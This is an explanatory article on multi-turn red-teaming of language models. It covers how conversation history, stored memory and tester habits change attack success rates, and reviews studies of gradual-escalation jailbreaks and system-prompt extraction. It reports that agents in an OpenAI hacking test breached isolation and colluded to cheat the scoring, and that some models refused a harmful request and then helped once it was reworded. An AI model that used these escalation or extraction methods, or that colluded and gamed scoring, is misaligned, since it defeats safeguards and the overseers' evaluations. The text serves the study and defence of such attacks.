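# Sequential and multi-turn red-teaming: how earlier prompts affect later tests of a language model

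## How one test can influence the next

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Attacks on a language model are mostly written prompts. A tester or a program writes prompts that might draw out behaviour the developer does not want, such as abuse, help with a crime or a stranger's private data, and notes which of them work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as a "structured testing effort" to find weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of AI developers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) also include the repair, in which developers update the model to avoid the harmful outputs that testers found by hand or by machine. In *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, analysts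 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) object that some people use the word for any testing of an AI system, when red-teaming is only one phase in the wider work of finding the system's faults.

Testers usually send hundreds or thousands of prompts, sometimes within the same chat. An earlier test can make a later one give a different result than it would have given alone, either by exposing a weakness or by hiding one.

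The *target* is the model or deployed system under test. A *probe* is one test prompt, or one short scripted test, used to check whether the target shows an unwanted behaviour. A *turn* is one user message and the target's reply, and a *conversation* is a series of turns that share the same running text. A *campaign* is the whole exercise, including its probes, testers, budget, order and rules for stopping. If a tester spends six turns getting help with an essay and then, in the same chat, asks the target to insult a classmate, that conversation has seven turns and one probe. A campaign might contain thousands of conversations like it.

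### Single questions and open conversations

Early work on chatbots used both isolated prompts and long conversations. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the attack in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model, the attacker model, wrote questions that might open a casual chat. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters called Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, answered them, and the researchers trained a smaller model to detect offensive answers. The chatbot received each question separately, preceded only by its standing instructions. Of half a million questions from the simplest version of the method, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

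Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, relied on people instead. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversations. The researchers used the interface to ask for about four turns, and most conversations had one to four. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Each paid task had five such conversations, usually on five different topics. In total, the researchers collected 38,961 attacks, and the workers reported success in roughly 35% of them.

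The gap between 35% and 3.7% does not show that conversations work nine times better than single questions, because the two projects attacked different models with different attackers, and in one project the people who made the attacks also graded them. To learn how a conversation affects a test, researchers have to change only the conversation. This is fairly easy because of how chat models work.

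### What the model receives at each turn

A chat model keeps no memory between messages. At every turn, it receives the whole conversation again and produces its reply from that text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's software sends the full history with each request. In the documentation's example, an opening greeting is 12 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models read text). The follow-up request is 30 tokens long because it also includes the greeting and the model's answer. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes requests to its models as "independent and stateless".

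Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, so that the developer sends only the newest message. The earlier text still counts as input, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier input tokens again with each new reply.

A model receives the earlier turns of a conversation as text, which a tester with API access can edit. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can write the earlier assistant messages in a request themselves instead of using Claude's actual replies. A tester can therefore place the same history before a probe a hundred times, or send the probe alone. Someone who tests a finished product through its chat window usually has less control and must build up the history turn by turn.

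The reply also depends on chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, repeating this until the reply is complete. Perez and colleagues limited each of their chatbot's draws to the most likely tokens, which together held 80% of the probability. Because of this randomness, the same probe can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next with no change to the target. Ganguli and colleagues used this by showing workers two replies per turn, which gave each attack twice as many chances to produce a harmful reply.

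In symbols, call the standing instructions $s$, the history $h$ and the probe $x$. The history covers everything in the conversation before the probe: earlier messages, earlier replies and the results of any tools the model has used. The reply $y$ is then a random draw from a distribution that depends on all three:

$$y \sim M(\cdot \mid s, h, x)$$

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the reply in much the same way, as the model's response to the dialogue history plus the new prompt. They argue that a model's safety depends on the state the conversation has reached.

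A *fresh context* is a new conversation in which $h$ is empty, so only $s$ comes before the probe. In a *shared context*, several probes follow one another in a single conversation, and each probe and its reply become part of the history for later probes. By the tenth probe, the history contains the nine earlier probes and the target's replies to them.

### Attack success rate and context effect

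Because replies vary, one attempt says little about a probe. Testers repeat it and report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the probe draws out the unwanted behaviour. Somebody or something has to decide whether each reply counts, and that person or model is the *judge*. If $J(y)$ equals 1 when the judge counts reply $y$ as a failure of the target and 0 otherwise, the attack success rate of probe $x$ after history $h$ is

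$$p(x \mid h) = \Pr[J(y) = 1], \quad y \sim M(\cdot \mid s, h, x)$$

with the standing instructions held constant. The *context effect* is the difference that the history makes:

$$\Delta(x, h) = p(x \mid h) - p(x \mid \text{no history})$$

A history *exposes* a weakness when this number is positive and *conceals* it when the number is negative.

Take an invented example. A tester sends the same probe in 100 fresh conversations and gets the unwanted behaviour in 20 of them. The tester then starts another 100 conversations, has the target do the same ten ordinary tasks in each (fix a spreadsheet formula, translate a paragraph and so on), and sends the identical probe at the end. This time the behaviour appears in 5. The context effect is 5% minus 20%, or minus 15 percentage points, so the ten tasks conceal the weakness. They do not remove it: anyone who opens a new chat still meets it one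 time in five. But a tester who only ever tried the probe once, at the end of a long working session, would have a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. (With 100 conversations on each side the figures are estimates, and the true drop could plausibly lie anywhere between about 6 and 24 points.)

The figure of minus 15 applies to this probe after this history, not to the model as a whole. Ten turns of a different kind, such as dark fiction that edges towards the subject of the probe, might raise the rate above 20%. If some histories raise the rate a lot and others lower it a lot, the average effect could be close to zero. A report of "no effect on average" can therefore be accurate even when the model has serious weaknesses in particular conversations.

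Both rates in the subtraction also have to come from the same judge applying the same standard. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges over identical replies from two models. One researcher's hand labels put the success rates at 4.2% and 5.0%, while the automated judges produced rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and its rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success but 1.3% when only a 5 did. Switching the judge or threshold between the two halves of the experiment might therefore produce an entire 3-point effect, though a 15-point effect would be well above differences of this size.

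### Three routes from one test to another

One test can influence the next most directly through the conversation itself. The target's input includes earlier messages and replies, which can shift its answer to the next probe. Perez and colleagues studied this by having an attacker model and a chatbot take turns for up to eight messages each. They generated 4,000 dialogues with each of several methods. Under all the methods that tried to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the dialogue went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive when more of the preceding replies had been. Perez and colleagues concluded that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies and that a system should end such dialogues early.

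That may well be right, but the experiment does not measure a context effect as defined above. The attacker model also read the dialogue, so its eighth message differed from its first and was perhaps more provoking. A dialogue with five offensive replies in a row may also have reached a topic that tends to draw offensive replies. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to keep the wording of the last message fixed and vary only what comes before it.

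Deployed systems can also keep state outside the conversation, such as saved notes about a user, so a new chat does not always start with a fresh context. For example, OpenAI's interface can store a conversation under a permanent identifier that developers may reuse across sessions and devices. If a test script reuses the identifier by accident, the new test will include the old messages.

The remaining way one test can influence the next is through whoever writes the next test, since human testers remember what worked. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers per set of five conversations, and some of those workers settled on a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, which they could reuse by changing the words in the blanks. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of all the attacks, so the data strongly reflects the habits of a small group.

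Earlier tests can also influence later ones when the attacker is automated. In one method, Perez and colleagues prompted an attacker model with five earlier questions as examples, favouring questions that had already drawn offensive replies. A question whose reply the classifier gave a 90% chance of being offensive was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply it gave a 10% chance. In another method, they trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, so its past successes changed the model itself. The share of questions that drew offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%. By then, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This is an example of *narrowing*, the tendency of a search to concentrate on a few kinds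 of attack and leave others untried.

Every one of those questions opened a new conversation, so the context effect cannot explain any of the rise. The chatbot was exactly as likely as before to answer any given question offensively, and the attacker model had moved towards the questions it answered badly. A campaign's overall success rate is an average over the probes it happens to contain:

$$R = \sum_x q(x)\, p(x \mid h)$$

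where $q(x)$ is the share of attempts that went to probe $x$, and $h$ is for simplicity the same throughout. The conversation and any outside state change the target's answer, and so change $p$. The memory of the person or program writing the probes changes which questions get asked, and so changes $q$. If one probe succeeds 20% of the time and another 2%, a campaign that splits its attempts evenly reports 11%, and a campaign that sends nine attempts in ten to the stronger probe reports about 18%, against the same target.

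Remembering past attacks can also help a tester produce more varied ones. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, gave an attacker model its own past attacks and rewarded it for new ones that both succeeded and differed from the old.

One test can often influence the next in several ways at once. Suppose the target refuses a probe, then the tester rewords it in the same chat and succeeds. The refusal may have changed how the target responds, since it is now part of the conversation history, and it also taught the tester to ask differently. The success alone doesn't show which of these mattered. Sending the second wording by itself, repeatedly, in fresh contexts would show how much of the success was due to the wording. Opening a new chat window may not be enough for this check, because it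 clears only the conversation, and anything the product has stored about the account may remain.

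## Checking what the deployed system keeps between tests

Stored information is not the only thing that can differ from one new chat to the next, because the developer can also replace the model behind the chat window overnight. Write $z$ for whatever the system has stored outside the conversation and $t$ for the current version of the model and its filters. The reply is then

$$y \sim M_t(\cdot \mid s, h, z, x)$$

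A context is fresh only if the history $h$ is empty and $z$ holds nothing from earlier tests. So before sending the first probe, testers need to list what might be in $z$, which parts of it they can clear, and how they would notice a change in $t$.

### What survives a new conversation

Saved memory is the first thing to check, because some chat products write short notes about a user and add them to later conversations. After several probes about poisons, the notes might record that the user writes crime novels, which could make the target more likely to answer the next probe, or that the user keeps asking about poisons, which could make it less likely to. Testers can usually read and delete these notes or turn the feature off, but deleting a chat may not delete the notes that came from it.

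Products also have to shorten chats that exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. They either drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. By the fiftieth turn, the history that a tester built up before the probe may have been reduced to two sentences. Starting a new chat removes the shortened history, unless the product also saves the summary. Testers who send the full text through an API can count the tokens and stay under the limit.

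Coding assistants and other agents also work with files. An early probe might leave a half-written script in the working folder or a browser logged in to a website, and a later probe might then succeed only because part of the task was already done. Testers who run the machine themselves can restore it to a clean copy before every probe. On a hosted product, they can delete the files they can see but must rely on the developer's assurance that everything else has been cleared.

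Testers cannot reset account restrictions. A developer that detects a run of harmful requests may warn the user, apply a stricter filter to the account or suspend it, and later probes may fail because of who is sending them. This can be hard to detect from outside. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) collected the experiences of researchers who test commercial models. One complaint was that in a closed system they could not tell whether a filter had caught their message, the model had declined to answer, or the interface had cut off the reply.

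Rate limits, which cap the number of requests per minute or per day, reset if the tester waits, but they can still distort results. A request over the limit returns an error, and a script that counts everything except a success as a refusal will make the target look safest in the busiest hours. A chat product may also move a heavy user to a smaller model when the daily allowance runs out, so later probes that day would test a different model.

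Developers also update models and filters during a campaign, sometimes without an announcement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays outside testers for certain kinds of successful attack and gives them a free model alias, a name that points to whichever model and classifiers (separate models that screen for harmful content) are live on its most advanced system. The alias lets Anthropic learn whether its current protections hold, but the target may change between a tester's Monday and Friday sessions. Many APIs also offer dated versions of a model, which help, though the filters around a dated model may still change. After an update, testers can sometimes go back to an old model; Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) mentions API access to certain retired models in special cases.

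Repeating a few fixed probes in new chats every day takes little effort and can reveal a change in the system. Suppose one probe succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts on Monday and 8 of 100 on Thursday. The drop is 12 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 22, so something has probably changed. Sending the same probe from a second account that has done no other testing helps to identify the cause. If the success rate drops on both accounts, an update is the likelier cause. If it drops only on the account used for other tests, the developer may have restricted that account. The comparison can mislead because developers sometimes release an update to only some users at first.

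### A harmless check for carry-over

Testers can look for stored information directly, with a made-up fact that the target could not guess and that no filter would object to.

1. In one chat, mention in passing that your boat is called *Pelican Thursday*, ask an ordinary question about varnish, and close the chat.
2. Open a new chat on the same account and ask what your boat is called, without giving any part of the name.
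3. Ask the same question from a second account that has never received the name.
4. On the first account, delete the chats, clear the saved memory and remove any files. Then open another new chat and ask again.

A correct answer at step 2 means that information crosses between chats, and a correct answer at step 4 means that the reset did not work. A correct answer at step 3 would be more alarming. It would probably mean that both accounts share a workspace or that the test script reuses an old conversation identifier.

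Each round needs a new name, because the questions and answers from earlier rounds also go into the record. The tester should repeat the check with the name in an uploaded file, in an agent's working folder and at the start of a very long chat. Some systems may save their notes after a delay, so it is worth asking again the next day. In one round, the tester should also switch memory on and explicitly ask the target to save the name. If the target still can't produce the name, the check is not working, and negative results from the other rounds are little evidence that the system keeps nothing.

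A negative result is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because a small number of attempts can miss carry-over. If the name doesn't appear in 20 independent attempts, the true rate of carry-over could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 attempts in which the name never appears.

Repeatedly asking the system to recall a name will not detect everything it has kept. The system may have kept the gist ("owns a boat") but not the name. It may also retrieve old material only when the new message resembles it, so a question about poisons could bring back all of the morning's tests even if a question about boats brought back nothing. A restriction on the account would not appear in the answer.

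A model can also have a fact in its input without giving any sign of it. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a secret code in the system prompts of three models and gave them simple copying tasks, some of which contained a fragment of the code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 20 tasks without the fragment but refused 10 of the 20 with it. It never mentioned the secret, so the change in how often it refused was the only sign that it had the code. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed every task in both groups, so it gave no sign of having the code in this test.

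The marker check therefore works best for detecting carry-over. To show that carry-over doesn't affect a particular probe, the tester has to send that probe many times from both a used account and a clean one and compare the success rates.

### Keeping automated runs apart

The copying tasks were a side experiment in a much larger study. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, at the University of Campinas in Brazil, tested 363 entries from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one API. They set up the project, Nevan, as a capture-the-flag game, in which the attacker wins by obtaining a hidden string (the flag). They gave every model the same 16-character code and ordered it never to reveal the code. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to extract the code and succeeded with 296 of the 363.

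The agent could reach the models only through a small server on the researchers' own machine. Every request had to include a model name and a chat identifier, which the server used to find the right conversation. A new chat started empty, and a continued chat received only its own earlier turns. Each identifier included the attack technique, the model and the time, so two batches running in parallel would not write to the same chat. The server logged every request and reply with a timestamp. When OpenRouter reported a rate limit, the server retried after 10, 30 and 60 seconds. It recorded other failures as errors, never as captures.

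The server also replaced the code with a placeholder in everything it sent back to the agent, so the agent received the result of each attack but not the code. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues say this was done to prevent contamination between interactions and other forms of cheating. All 363 models were guarding the same string, and a capture meant an exact match in the reply. If the code had appeared in one reply, the agent could have put it into its next message, and any model that repeated the message would have counted as captured.

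The separation had gaps. The code and the log sat in a folder whose README told agents not to open it, so this part of the design relied on the agent following instructions. The researcher later read the transcripts of every session and found that none of the captures had used forbidden material. Each attempt was separate for the target, but the agent kept notes on techniques from session to session, so what worked on one model could shape what it tried on the next. One API key also served the whole catalogue, so separate chats would not have protected later tests if OpenRouter had restricted the account. The game left out tools, document retrieval and saved memory, which makes it much easier to isolate than a finished product.

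A much larger failure of isolation happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of its models' hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to cheat the scoring, so their runs were not independent tests.

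Even mild sharing reduces what a large number of runs can show. If the results of any two runs have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ runs give about as much information about the average success rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 runs and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 17. A tester who reports the margin of error for 100 independent runs would then be claiming far more precision than the data supports.

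### When the developer suspends the tester

Outside testers depend on accounts that the developer can close, and a suspension can end a campaign before it reaches the most serious probes. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and Midjourney suspended accounts most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but they describe one case in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced existing works. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

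The threat of suspension also affects which tests people run. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that it gave them a reason to choose milder attacks, or to stick to text when images might cause more trouble. If testers avoid the probes most likely to get them banned, their published results will cover the worst behaviour least. It is unclear how common this is, because the evidence comes from informal conversations with people who chose to do safety research anyway, and leaves out anyone the rules deterred altogether.

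Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing findings. Under the technical one, it would also make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. A researcher's harmful prompts look much like a criminal's, so they proposed either having universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or reviewing suspensions afterwards through a transparent appeal and reinstating those who acted in good faith. They also asked that companies not be the sole judges of good faith.

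By 2026, developers had only partly accommodated outside red-teamers. Anthropic's programme for outside researchers offers free API credits, usually $1,000, but doesn't exempt red-teamers from its usage policy. The company takes action whenever an organisation's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds", and its description of the programme doesn't include the figures. It also advises research groups to share one organisation ID, so one tester's prompts could bring a colleague closer to a threshold even if the two never share a chat.

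Anthropic points red-teamers to two other routes. Close collaborators of its staff can apply for an exemption, and people who specialise in getting past safeguards can apply to the bug bounty. The bounty pays up to $35,000 for a new attack that works across a set of dangerous biology questions. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's permission to publish an attack, even after the company has fixed the weakness.

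Under OpenAI's usage policies, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, users who get around the safeguards may lose access and can appeal. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as security flaws. Its terms for vetted biology researchers, *Trusted access for biology research*, let the company take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "in its sole discretion". Longpre and colleagues had objected to similar wording in other companies' policies two years earlier.

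In January, HackerOne (2026), which hosts Anthropic's bounty, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Any organisation can adopt it to give researchers authorisation and legal protection. But as Longpre and colleagues pointed out, legal protection alone does not stop a company from suspending a researcher's account.

Testers should therefore settle this with the developer before they start, including which accounts they may use and whom to contact if one stops working. They should also ask what an exemption changes. If it only prevents suspension, the results still apply to ordinary users. If it also relaxes the filters, the testers are attacking a less protected system than the one the public uses.

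## What isolated single prompts miss

Sending every probe in a fresh context makes results easy to repeat, but it cannot find a weakness that appears only after some conversation. The best-known early evidence of such weaknesses is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 study by Nathaniel Li, Ziwen Han and colleagues. (A jailbreak is one or more messages that get a model past its safeguards.) Human testers held conversations to attack defences that had kept the success rates of automated single-message attacks below 10%. The testers succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests used to compare attacks.

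The single-message tests clearly made these defences look much safer than they were. But the study replaced programs with people and single messages with conversations at the same time. A skilled person might have outperformed the attack programs with one message too, so the study leaves open how much of the gap came from the conversation history.

The testers' conversations became a dataset called MHJ, which contains 537 conversations of 2 to 34 turns. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later ran the MHJ attacks against GPT-5. The attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with Llama Guard as the judge model and 42.2% with GPT-4o-mini. Replayed attacks are likely to be weaker, because a recorded script cannot respond to what the new target says as the original testers could. The judges' disagreement makes it hard to say how much weaker.

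### Success by number of turns

Song and colleagues, at Simon Fraser University and Microsoft Research, also built a much larger set of conversations. They trained three small open models to turn a harmful request into a script of two to six user messages, and tried each script on several open target models. They kept the scripts that succeeded in at least 75% of the pairings of target and judge, trained the small models again on those, and repeated the process. The final set has 10,389 scripts covering 2,665 distinct requests.

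For comparison with the scripted conversations, another attack program wrote one-message versions of the same requests. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by as much as 44.8%.

This comparison favours the conversations. Every scripted conversation was chosen because it had already worked on several models, whereas the single messages came from a different program and had not passed the same filter. Picking out the categories where single messages succeeded least often also exaggerates the gap, since some of those low rates will have been due to chance.

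A smaller experiment avoids part of the problem. Song and colleagues took 50 requests they had not used in training and sent each one unchanged to three targets. They then had their trained models turn the same requests into conversations.

| Target | Original request, one message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
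| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations succeeded more often than single messages on all three targets, but the differences are far smaller than in the main comparison, and on Llama-3.1-8B the longer conversations did worse than the shorter ones. Small samples also make the rates imprecise. A rate of 8% means four successes out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The longer scripts had strayed further from the original requests, probably because the writers had learned mostly from scripts of two to six turns, so the drop on Llama may be due to the scripts' quality rather than their length. The single message was the bare request with no attempt at persuasion, so here too the attacker changed along with the number of turns.

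*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' safety changed from turn to turn. Human annotators created 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English, each 3 to 10 turns long, by chatting with GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM and using seven strategies to steer the chat towards something unsafe. Cao and colleagues then gave these dialogues to 19 models as conversation history, and a judge model scored each new reply from 1 to 10. Under one strategy, which builds an argument on false premises, safety scores fluctuated over the first three turns and fell clearly after the fourth.

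The fall is real, but the later messages may just be more provoking than the earlier ones, as may also be true of the dialogues that Perez and colleagues generated. The annotators also tended to stop once an attack had clearly worked or failed, so the dialogues that reached late turns are not a random sample.

Length alone doesn't seem to make an attack effective. Cao and colleagues found that gradually changing the topic or hiding the subject behind pronouns and neutral descriptions had little effect on four of the stronger models, though those dialogues also had several turns. False arguments, reversed questions and role play were much more effective.

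Their overall success rates are harder to interpret than their turn-by-turn scores. They gave each dialogue the score of its worst reply and counted anything below 7 as a successful attack. By that measure, the weakest model, Baichuan2-7B-Chat, failed in 69.6% of dialogues. But using the worst reply makes long dialogues look more dangerous even if the risk per reply stays the same. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of scoring below 7, a three-turn dialogue would fail 14% of the time and a ten-turn dialogue 40%.

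### When no single message is harmful

A single-prompt test sometimes finds nothing because no single prompt is harmful on its own. For example, a user might share a photo of hikers near a cliff edge and ask which rocks look unstable. That question is sensible if the user is planning a safe walk, but the model should refuse to answer it if the user has just said they want to push someone off.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this cliff as one of their illustrations in *MTMCS-Bench*. They wrote three-turn dialogues about 752 images and gave each a safe and an unsafe version. In the escalating dialogues, both versions open with the same two innocent questions, and only the last question differs. In the "context-switch" dialogues, only the unsafe version states a harmful aim at the start, and the two follow-up questions are the same in both versions. They tested 15 models that accept images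 and text, and GPT-5-mini scored the replies to unsafe dialogues from 1 (went along with the harm or failed to notice it) to 5 (handled it well).

These dialogues show a gap in the definition of the context effect. The target may give exactly the same answer about unstable rocks in a fresh context, so that the history doesn't change its behaviour but does change whether that behaviour is a failure. A judge therefore has to read the history as well as the reply, which makes the verdict $J(h, x, y)$ rather than $J(y)$. A campaign that judges each reply on its own will miss these cases even if all of its probes share a conversation.

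In their case studies, Liu and colleagues describe models that refuse an unsafe request and then help with it once the user asks in more innocent terms. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.2 90B both refused to answer an opening question about performance-enhancing drugs, then answered follow-up questions about physical attributes and what to monitor, which could serve the same purpose. A tester who sent only the opening question would have recorded a refusal. Liu and colleagues don't count how often models refused and then helped.

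The scores for the whole set are less dramatic but cover every model. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.40 when the harmful aim emerged gradually and 4.50 when the user stated it at the start. For GPT-5-mini, the averages were 2.77 and 4.22. Nine of the 15 models did worse under gradual escalation, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better, scoring 4.32 on the escalating dialogues and 4.00 on the others. Liu and colleagues cut off every reply at 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so the scores may miss harmful detail that would have come later.

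The models tested in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail.

### Drift without an attacker

Earlier context can also change a model's answers when nobody is trying to attack it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models 51 survey questions on political subjects such as gun control and abortion. The models then either read a text of up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched the subject on the web, before answering the same questions again.

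Reading changed 27.2% of Grok 4's answers, 18.4% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 13.5% of GPT-5's. Research had less effect, changing 10.8% of Grok 4's answers and 1.7% of GPT-5's. Geng and colleagues attribute the smaller effect partly to the research tool, which tended to keep short excerpts and summaries rather than whole documents. Some changes will be due to chance, but they report that reading moved the stated opinions towards the politics of the text, which chance would not explain.

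The models' actions also changed, though not always by the same amount. Research changed 1.7% of GPT-5's stated opinions, but 9.9% of its choices in tasks where the options implied a political position. A tester who only asks for the model's views before and after a long session could therefore miss a change in its actions.

These are political opinions, and a model that changes its answers about gun control hasn't necessarily become more likely to help with a crime. Geng and colleagues included safety questions in another part of the study, where a second model tried to persuade the first to change its answers. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after a debate and 72.7% when the other model used information to persuade it. Those figures combine moral dilemmas with safety questions on which the models had initially disagreed, so they don't show that GPT-5's safeguards collapsed. Some of GPT-5's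 changes may have been towards more caution, because Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the unsafe requests, and Geng and colleagues say this tended to persuade its partner that they were harmful.

OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in ordinary use in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*. It wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first talks about suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The post gave no failure rates, so it doesn't show how common this is or how long a conversation has to be before it happens. Still, OpenAI can see far more long conversations than any outside researcher, and it had little reason to exaggerate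 its own product's weakness.

### Why a history might weaken safeguards

Perhaps the target reads each message largely on its own, without connecting it to the others. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing 15 models whole dialogues and asking them to pick the user's purpose from four options. On the unsafe dialogues, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 63% of the time when the purpose emerged gradually and 88% when the user had stated it. All but one of the models did better when the purpose was stated first. So models do have trouble recognising intent that is spread over several turns.

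Failure to recognise a harmful purpose can't fully explain the unsafe replies, though. When the purpose was stated first, GPT-4.1 could name it 88% of the time, yet its replies in those dialogues averaged only 2.85 out of 5 for safety. It often seems to have recognised the purpose when asked about it and helped anyway. Liu and colleagues also tested a defence by attaching a fixed defensive sentence to each user message sent to Qwen3-VL-8B. In dialogues with a stated purpose, the model's safety score rose from 2.87 to 4.05, even though its ability to pick out the harmful purpose fell from 76% to 54%.

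Another possibility is that the model stays consistent with its earlier replies. After several turns of helpful answers, another helpful answer is a likely continuation of the text. In the dialogues that Perez and colleagues generated, offensive replies tended to follow other offensive replies, which fits this idea but is only a correlation. Most of the targets in Cao and colleagues' study were continuing conversations whose earlier replies came from a different model. If those replies influenced the targets, a model can be affected by earlier answers it didn't write, as long as they appear on its side of the conversation. But Cao and colleagues did not vary the replies, so their study doesn't show how much influence they had.

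In their 2026 study of state-dependent failures, Li and colleagues ran a more direct test by keeping the final query fixed and changing the conversation history before it. They found that models that look robust to isolated queries can fail quickly and repeatably over a structured conversation. They attribute this partly to feedback, in which each reply makes the next step easier. Because a second model steered the attack by adjusting its messages to the target's replies, the overall failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary long chats.

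The remaining explanation concerns what happens inside the model. Li and colleagues tracked its internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and report a steady drift away from those associated with refusal. Tracking can show only that the drift accompanies a failure, not that it causes one. Li and colleagues also cite causal evidence from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a single direction in a model's internal space linked to refusal and stopped the model from refusing by suppressing it. That experiment used individual prompts and direct access to the model's internals. The claim that conversation shifts the representations far enough away from refusal to cause a failure combines the two results and is still partly an inference.

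To study the drift in political opinions, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each survey question from the reading material and asked again. After reading a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases, whether the texts were complete or missing the 200 most relevant sentences. Giving the models only the relevant sentences did not reliably reproduce the shift. Geng and colleagues concluded that the general framing of the text mattered more than particular facts about the topic, but that the underlying mechanism is unclear. The test covered ten survey topics and two models. Their method identified relevant sentences by similar wording, so it could have left in passages that made the same argument in other words.

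In the same study, the effect of length depended on the political slant of the texts. The shift kept growing as the models read from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens of conservative text, but with progressive text any shift usually came early and more reading added little. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models already leaned progressive and so had less room to move in that direction. If a similar ceiling applies to safeguards, a target that already answers a probe freely in a fresh context will change little after earlier prompts, however many there are.

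### More turns are also more tries

The main objection to most of this evidence is that a conversation gives the attacker more chances. Someone who sends ten messages and reads ten replies can abandon what isn't working and try something else. Many studies compare the result with a single message that had one chance. Li and colleagues, for instance, count a conversation as a safety failure if any reply within the turn limit gets the judge's worst score, so each turn gives the attacker another chance to succeed.

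Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If a single message succeeds 8% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it in 15 fresh conversations will succeed at least once about 71% of the time. This increase is roughly as large as the gap between the automated attacks and the human testers of 2024, and it doesn't depend on conversation history.

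Repeated attempts at a request are not fully independent, because some requests work almost every time and others almost never. Song and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by running each script up to ten times. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, 26.6% of the scripts succeeded on the first try, 66.5% within five tries and 77.9% within ten. If every try had the same independent chance of success, about 95% would have succeeded within ten. Still, repetition nearly tripled the success rate with no change to the wording or the number of turns.

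Extra tries cannot explain why the models Geng and colleagues tested changed their political answers after reading a book, since nobody was searching for a change. Nor can they explain why a question that is harmless alone becomes harmful after a stated threat. They could, however, account for much of the difference in results between automated single messages and persistent human testers. Paired datasets like the one by Gibbs and colleagues, which put the same request into single-turn and multi-turn form, control for differences in what the attacker asks for. Measuring how much the history itself adds also requires a budget-matched test, in which the single-message attacker gets as many tries as the conversation has turns.

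## What several tests in one conversation can hide

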